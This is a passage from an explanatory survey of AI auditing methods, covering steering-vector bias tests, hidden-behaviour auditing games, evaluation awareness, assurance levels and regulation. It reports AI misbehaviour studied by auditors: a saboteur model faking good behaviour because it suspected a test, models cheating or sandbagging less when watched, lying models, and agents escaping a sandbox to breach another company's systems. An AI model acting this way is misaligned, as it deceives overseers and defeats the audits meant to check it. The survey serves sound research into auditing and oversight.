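The loan auditor has a more specific question than the teams in these games. She wants to know whether the bank's model takes an applicant's sex into account, and editing the stated sex won't show what the model infers from other details. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, suggest changing the model's internal representation of sex instead. For a credit decision, the method works like this:

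1. Compute a steering vector, v, from sentences that reflect gender stereotypes.
2. Take an application that doesn't state the applicant's sex, and record the model's activations, h, at one layer.
3. Remove the part of h that lies along v, and then add a chosen amount of v, from λ = −1 (masculine) to λ = 1 (feminine).
4. Let the model finish, and record the probability it gives to "bad credit risk".

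The third step is

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is v scaled to length one, and ρ measures how far h already lies along it compared with neutral texts. The auditor repeats this for different values of λ and many applications, then fits a straight line to the results. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to sex. If the probability of "bad" fell steadily from 40% at λ = −1 to 30% at λ = 1, the slope would be −5 percentage points. The auditor decides in advance how close to zero it has to be.

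Cyberey and colleagues tried this on 1,000 German loan applications. Changing the stated sex altered a small Llama model's results by less than 1%, but steering showed a sensitivity of about 5%, with men rated as worse risks. The team also asked models to predict court verdicts from a defendant's speech. For Saul-7B, a legal model, black-box testing showed a racial difference in conviction rates of about 2.5%, while steering showed a sensitivity of about 20%. Both methods found little bias in most models on university admissions and medical questions, which suggests that steering doesn't find bias everywhere.

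The size of these numbers is less certain. When the researchers computed the race vector from different texts, Saul-7B's figure fell from 19.7 to 4.6, although the other models' results changed much less. Black-box testing was even less consistent. It gave 2.9 for Saul-7B when the defendant's dialect indicated race and −14.7, a bias in the opposite direction, when the prompt stated race.

What the vector represents is also debatable. Since it comes from stereotyped sentences, it may include traits and occupations associated with sex in the model's training data. Cyberey and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a model can discriminate through such associations. They found that black-box measurements moved closer to the steering results when the inputs contained strong indirect clues to gender, so the method seems to detect a real risk. However, the slope measures how the model responds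 to a change in its activations, and an auditor would need other evidence to say how many real applicants the model has treated unfairly. Even so, this is close to the stated requirement and compliance test that Avin and colleagues wanted in 2021.

### Planted and natural behaviour

A tool that finds planted behaviour may not find behaviour that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations. An aim that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find. But in ordinary training, developers do not usually teach a model to resist confessing, so some natural faults may be easier to find than planted ones.

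A planted behaviour can also be too weak to make a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama. Only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour on prompts meant to trigger it. The study's new method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven. *Pando* (2026) argues that a game can't isolate what interpretability adds if prompting alone can extract the secret.

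Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another AI to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, SAEs or a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary language than with the conversation alone.

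The tools produced relevant information but rarely connected it. For instance, they would mention both the parameter names and the error without indicating that one caused the other. The newer tool's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This is a serious negative result because similar tools had helped in games with planted behaviour. It is less conclusive about hidden aims, since the odd behaviour was already visible in the conversation. The researchers also excluded steering and other interventions, which could have come close to revealing the answer directly. Those methods produced the strongest findings in the chocolate case and the bias audit.

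### When models recognise a test

Black-box tools did best on AuditBench, but their evidence is less reliable if a model behaves differently under test. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often recognise when they are being tested and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so tracking what the agents do is increasingly important. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster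 than the team had anticipated.

A model that suspects it is being tested could mislead an auditor. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs refused an unauthorised request after reasoning that the situation might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. The auditor could read this reasoning, but a model that kept it out of its written text would have looked well behaved.

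Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

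A newer model may be more sensitive to signs that it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports adding a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a fall that large would make the results of a purely behavioural audit look much better than they should.

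An auditor can use interpretability tools to look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express, or to suppress it, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 43% of audit transcripts for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and 36% for its Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internals linked a belief that it was in a test to a specific choice it made. Both figures come from an Anthropic system card. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the card for giving little idea of how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the behavioural results. The readings may also be wrong, and because nobody planted the awareness, there is no ground truth to check them against.

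### Can an audit show that nothing is hidden?

No current tool can show that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and she uses a tool that finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance is still about 4.5%. On the hardest AuditBench models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and at that rate the chance would fall only to about 8%.

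Repeating the audit would help less than this arithmetic suggests, because an agent tends to miss the same behaviours each time. Using different tools should help more. The agent found a model's excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 audits through conversation alone, and in 41 with Petri's transcripts. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits through conversation alone, and in only 37 with Petri. Researchers would know the success rate of even a good combination only for the kinds of behaviour they thought to plant.

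The standard for clearing a model in these games is modest. To win the sandbagging game, the investigators had to rate a harmless model as no more than 50% likely to be sandbagging. In the saboteur game, the auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50% for the harmless models, but would have followed up some warning signs in a real audit.

An auditor can make a stronger claim about a specific property. If the bank's model passes the steering test, she can report that its sensitivity to sex stayed below an agreed threshold on the applications tested. That result depends on how well the vector captures sex, and it doesn't cover age or race.

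## Do audit proposals, laws and actual audits use interpretability?

Most detailed proposals for AI audits include interpretability, but usually as something for auditors to use in the future. Outside auditors have so far worked mainly from models' outputs and company documents, partly because companies rarely let outsiders see a model's internals. Auditors also disagree about how much that access would help them.

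### How far inside does an auditor need to look?

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research in London, traces an AI system's effects on the world back to causes that include its behaviour, available tools, capabilities, internal mechanisms and training. They argue that testing behaviour can reveal a dangerous capability but can't conclusively rule one out. If an auditor could establish from a model's internals that it lacked any knowledge of dangerous pathogens, she could predict that it would fail to explain how to make a bioweapon.

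Sharkey and colleagues rank interpretability among their high-priority research questions. But they say mechanistic interpretability is in its infancy, and that current methods can't support confident claims about behaviour outside tests. They recommend adding interpretability to evaluations as soon as possible, improving behavioural tests in the meantime, and arranging secure access for outsiders in advance. They don't cite the 2020 report, although one of them, Charlotte Stix, co-wrote it.

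Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make a fuller case for white-box access. They do cite the 2020 report, as one of several sources for the point that an audit's effectiveness depends on the auditor's access. They give three main reasons to look inside:

- *Stronger attacks.* With access to a model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and reusing the result.
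- *Fine-tuning.* A little further training can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had trained the model to withhold.
- *Interpretability.* Black-box tests can find failures, but a finite number of them can't rule failures out. An understanding of the model's computations could provide evidence that a failure won't occur.

Their example of the third is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only try many conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, she can train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no probe can do it, the model has no basis for treating them differently. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely give such a clear result in practice. A capable model probably represents a user's stated politics, and that wouldn't show that it panders to them. A failed probe wouldn't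 rule out pandering either, because another probe might succeed.

Casper and colleagues concede that methods for identifying what a model represents are imperfect, and that nobody has worked out how to scale up a thorough analysis. They also accept that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, particularly on language models, and that deep access doesn't guarantee a rigorous audit. Much of their case for white-box access therefore rests on attacks and fine-tuning, which would justify it even if interpretability made no further progress.

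They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. To protect trade secrets, a company could let auditors run any analysis on its servers without letting them copy the weights, or have them work on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

A practising auditor of algorithms disagreed within weeks, in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The main objection is that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not find out why. The post argues that explaining and repairing the fault is an engineer's job, and that an auditor who also repaired faults would have an incentive to find problems she could fix. It dismisses most explanations of algorithms as nonsense, and argues that an auditor needn't care about a system's reasoning if the system consistently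 passes a good set of discrimination tests.

mathbabe also rejects the claim that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. In these audits the company supplies its historical data, sometimes because a regulator insists, and the auditor checks how the system treated real people. For the loan model, this is a strong method. If the model infers sex indirectly and marks women down, their approval rates will show it. The auditor would still have to work out how much of any gap reflects real differences in ability to repay. A commenter on the post raised a similar worry about confounding factors in historical data.

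The two sides mostly have different audits in mind. mathbabe audits systems that already make decisions about people and have left records of those decisions. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with general-purpose models before release, when no such records exist, and with rare failures or hidden abilities that ordinary use might not reveal. The two sides also disagree less about access than the titles suggest, because a company's records of its past decisions are non-public, and an auditor who has them has more than black-box access.

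Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access helps with different questions. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each network could access, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had, as a measure of computing power.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

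gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

where f(x) is the prediction and A marks the group. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. A larger auditor network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries helped by a similar amount if the network was large enough. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough of them.

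In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different input. A bank could do the same by answering the auditor's test application with its decision on another one. An auditor who saw only the decision did no better than chance, however many queries she made. Seeing the model's raw score helped, as did seeing its hidden layers. The layer closest to the input was useful even when she already had the others, plausibly because it keeps information about which input the model really processed.

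The third task was to detect lies by four language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the auditor averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer, it averaged 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and those activations, 0.98. Adding more layers made almost no difference. But with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, and more access sometimes lowered the score.

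The fairness and manipulation results come from small artificial classifiers, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial models. Still, the pattern supports mathbabe's argument about fairness and Casper and colleagues' argument about developers who might cheat. Auditors can also use the results in negotiations, because a company that won't share a whole model might share one layer's activations, which gave most of the benefit in lie detection.

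### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sets out how outsiders could audit the companies with the most capable models. Seven of the group, including Brundage, had also worked on the 2020 report. The group wants independent auditors with secure access to non-public information to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards.

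They want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead. A company may run many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer safeguards. It may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Even a perfect interpretability tool wouldn't be enough for the loan auditor if the bank showed her one model and used another on its customers.

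The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. Access accumulates from one level to the next.

| Level | Access to the system | Main technical methods | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, with their written reasoning and scores for possible next words | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to provoke failures | Possible now |
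| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, which includes some internal information; samples of training logs | Repeating some of the company's tests; using internals to look for deliberate underperformance | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data | Continuous monitoring; comprehensive interpretability research | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure | Checks on hardware; several independent audit teams; attacks on the monitoring tools themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

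An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and relies heavily on what the company says. An AAL-2 audit lasts months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditors interview staff, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. An AAL-3 audit lasts years and covers all of the company's activities. An AAL-4 audit should detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company, and could help verify an agreement between the United States and China. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

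Interpretability has a limited use at AAL-2. Auditors use access to model internals to help them look for "sandbagging and other difficult-to-detect behaviors", which could make test results misleading. But probes failed to identify sandbagging models reliably in the sandbagging auditing game, so a negative result from an AAL-2 auditor would be weak evidence that a model isn't doing it.

AAL-3 is much more demanding, because it calls for "comprehensive interpretability research on models". The proposal doesn't define "comprehensive" or specify what result would satisfy an auditor. According to the proposal, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically and organisationally feasible, and the early 2027 date assumes significant investment soon. Interpretability was only one of several obstacles. Auditors at this level also need reliable records of how the company uses its computing power to rule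 out large undisclosed training runs.

To make AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible, Brundage and colleagues recommend a research programme with six priority areas:

- testing models without revealing confidential information;
- proving how a company trained a model and used its computing power;
- detecting changes that could invalidate an earlier audit;
- trying to defeat the verification systems;
- identifying a model by a "fingerprint" in its behaviour;
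- mathematically proving properties of the software that auditors rely on.

Interpretability isn't among these areas, although the authors considered it important enough to include in AAL-3. The programme concentrates on whether auditors' information is complete and stays current, and how to share it safely. The authors present the areas as examples, and interpretability already has its own funders. Confidential testing could help interpretability indirectly if it let outsiders run their tools on models that companies won't hand over.

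But AAL-3 depends on research that the programme doesn't include. General interpretability research may not establish what an auditor needs to know: how often a tool misses a problem, how often it raises a false alarm, and what findings would justify a favourable conclusion. The 2020 report recommended interpretability research with auditing in mind for much the same reason.

### What an audit report should record

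An auditor with good access can still misuse the evidence. In the experiment in which a language model wrote reports on policy passages, Yoo had reviewers score the reports' usefulness from 1 to 5. The reports averaged 4.68 when the model received the passage and a summary of its main points, and this rose slightly to 4.92 when it also received evidence from another model's internals. With the internal evidence but no summary, the average fell to 4.00, and the reports tied their claims less closely to the passage. Adding the internal evidence increased misuse of evidence in all 60 cases, with or without the summary.

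The worst reports could look convincing, so a reader could easily miss their misuse of evidence. When Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage, 39 of the 60 reports were still largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence. The auditor model could read the passage itself, so it reached reasonable conclusions and attached irrelevant citations to them. Only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Both models were small and the task was to interpret policy, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the problem would occur in audits of leading AI systems.

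Yoo concludes that reviewers need to know what evidence was available, what the auditor cited, and whether irrelevant evidence would have produced similar confidence. The loan auditor could list the SAE features she examined, including those she didn't use, and repeat the analysis with features from unrelated applications. If she reached the same conclusion, it didn't depend on the original features. She should also consider the actual lending decisions, and not treat a large number of citations as a sign of quality.

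The audit report also has to describe the auditor's access. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know an audit's access and methods to interpret it properly. A finding of no hidden aim is much weaker evidence after a week of conversations with the model than after months with its weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the scope, the assurance level and the assumptions behind their conclusions, and to withdraw findings when those assumptions no longer hold.

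### Laws and commitments

Some legal duties concern outcomes, and an auditor can meet them without interpretability. For example, New York City requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. These audits are close to the work mathbabe describes, and the results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that data would help such an auditor more than access to a model's internals.

Duties to explain decisions come closer to requiring interpretability. According to Casper and colleagues, people in the European Union who are harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which can help them obtain a remedy. Casper and colleagues also cite a report in which NIST, the US standards agency, describes an accurate explanation as one that correctly reflects the reason for an output or the system's process. This standard is very similar to the 2020 report's criterion of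 faithfulness, and just as hard for an outsider to check.

Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by newer rules for the most capable models. They found that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security but only partly cover the other two. Brundage and colleagues also found few substantive standards in existing regulation, which generally requires companies to have some kind of safety and security policy. Even where a rule covers a risk, an auditor could therefore have full access to a model but no agreed test to apply.

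Outside audits are nevertheless becoming a requirement. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, and companies that made commitments to the White House in September 2026 are to have outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Whether those auditors use interpretability will depend largely on their access and the standards they apply. Government agencies could also ask for audits at a specified assurance level before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. An agency that insisted on AAL-3 would in effect require interpretability research.

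### What developers and outside auditors have done

Developers' assessments of their own models have made the most use of interpretability. The clearest example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Anthropic also reported readings of Mythos 5.2's internals in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. These assessments are useful, but they aren't third-party audits, because Anthropic trained the models, chose the tools, interpreted the results and decided whether to release the models.

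System cards often make outside evaluators' work hard to assess too. Brundage and colleagues found that some mention these evaluators only in general terms and leave out details of their methods. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, don't name the evaluators.

Outsiders have had much less access than developers. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no public case in which external auditors had more than black-box access and limited documentation for a leading proprietary model. By December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, a few government institutes had tried deeper access, such as reading models' reasoning and internal documents. Most evaluators still had only black-box access, and white-box access remained "highly limited". But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its internals, though not necessarily its training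 data.

Some outside reviews have covered more than a model's outputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits, although three of them work at METR. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, which gives each company a check by outsiders who have relevant expertise but work for a competitor.

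Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have run the only test so far, a small one, of a way to give auditors deeper access safely. They used PySyft, a system that uses protected hardware to run an evaluation without exposing the company's model or the evaluator's tests. The test involved only small models that aren't in commercial use, and PySyft would have to become much more efficient to work on leading models.

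A serious incident doesn't guarantee outside investigators better access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that this was the only external investigation. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The breach also didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, which defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.
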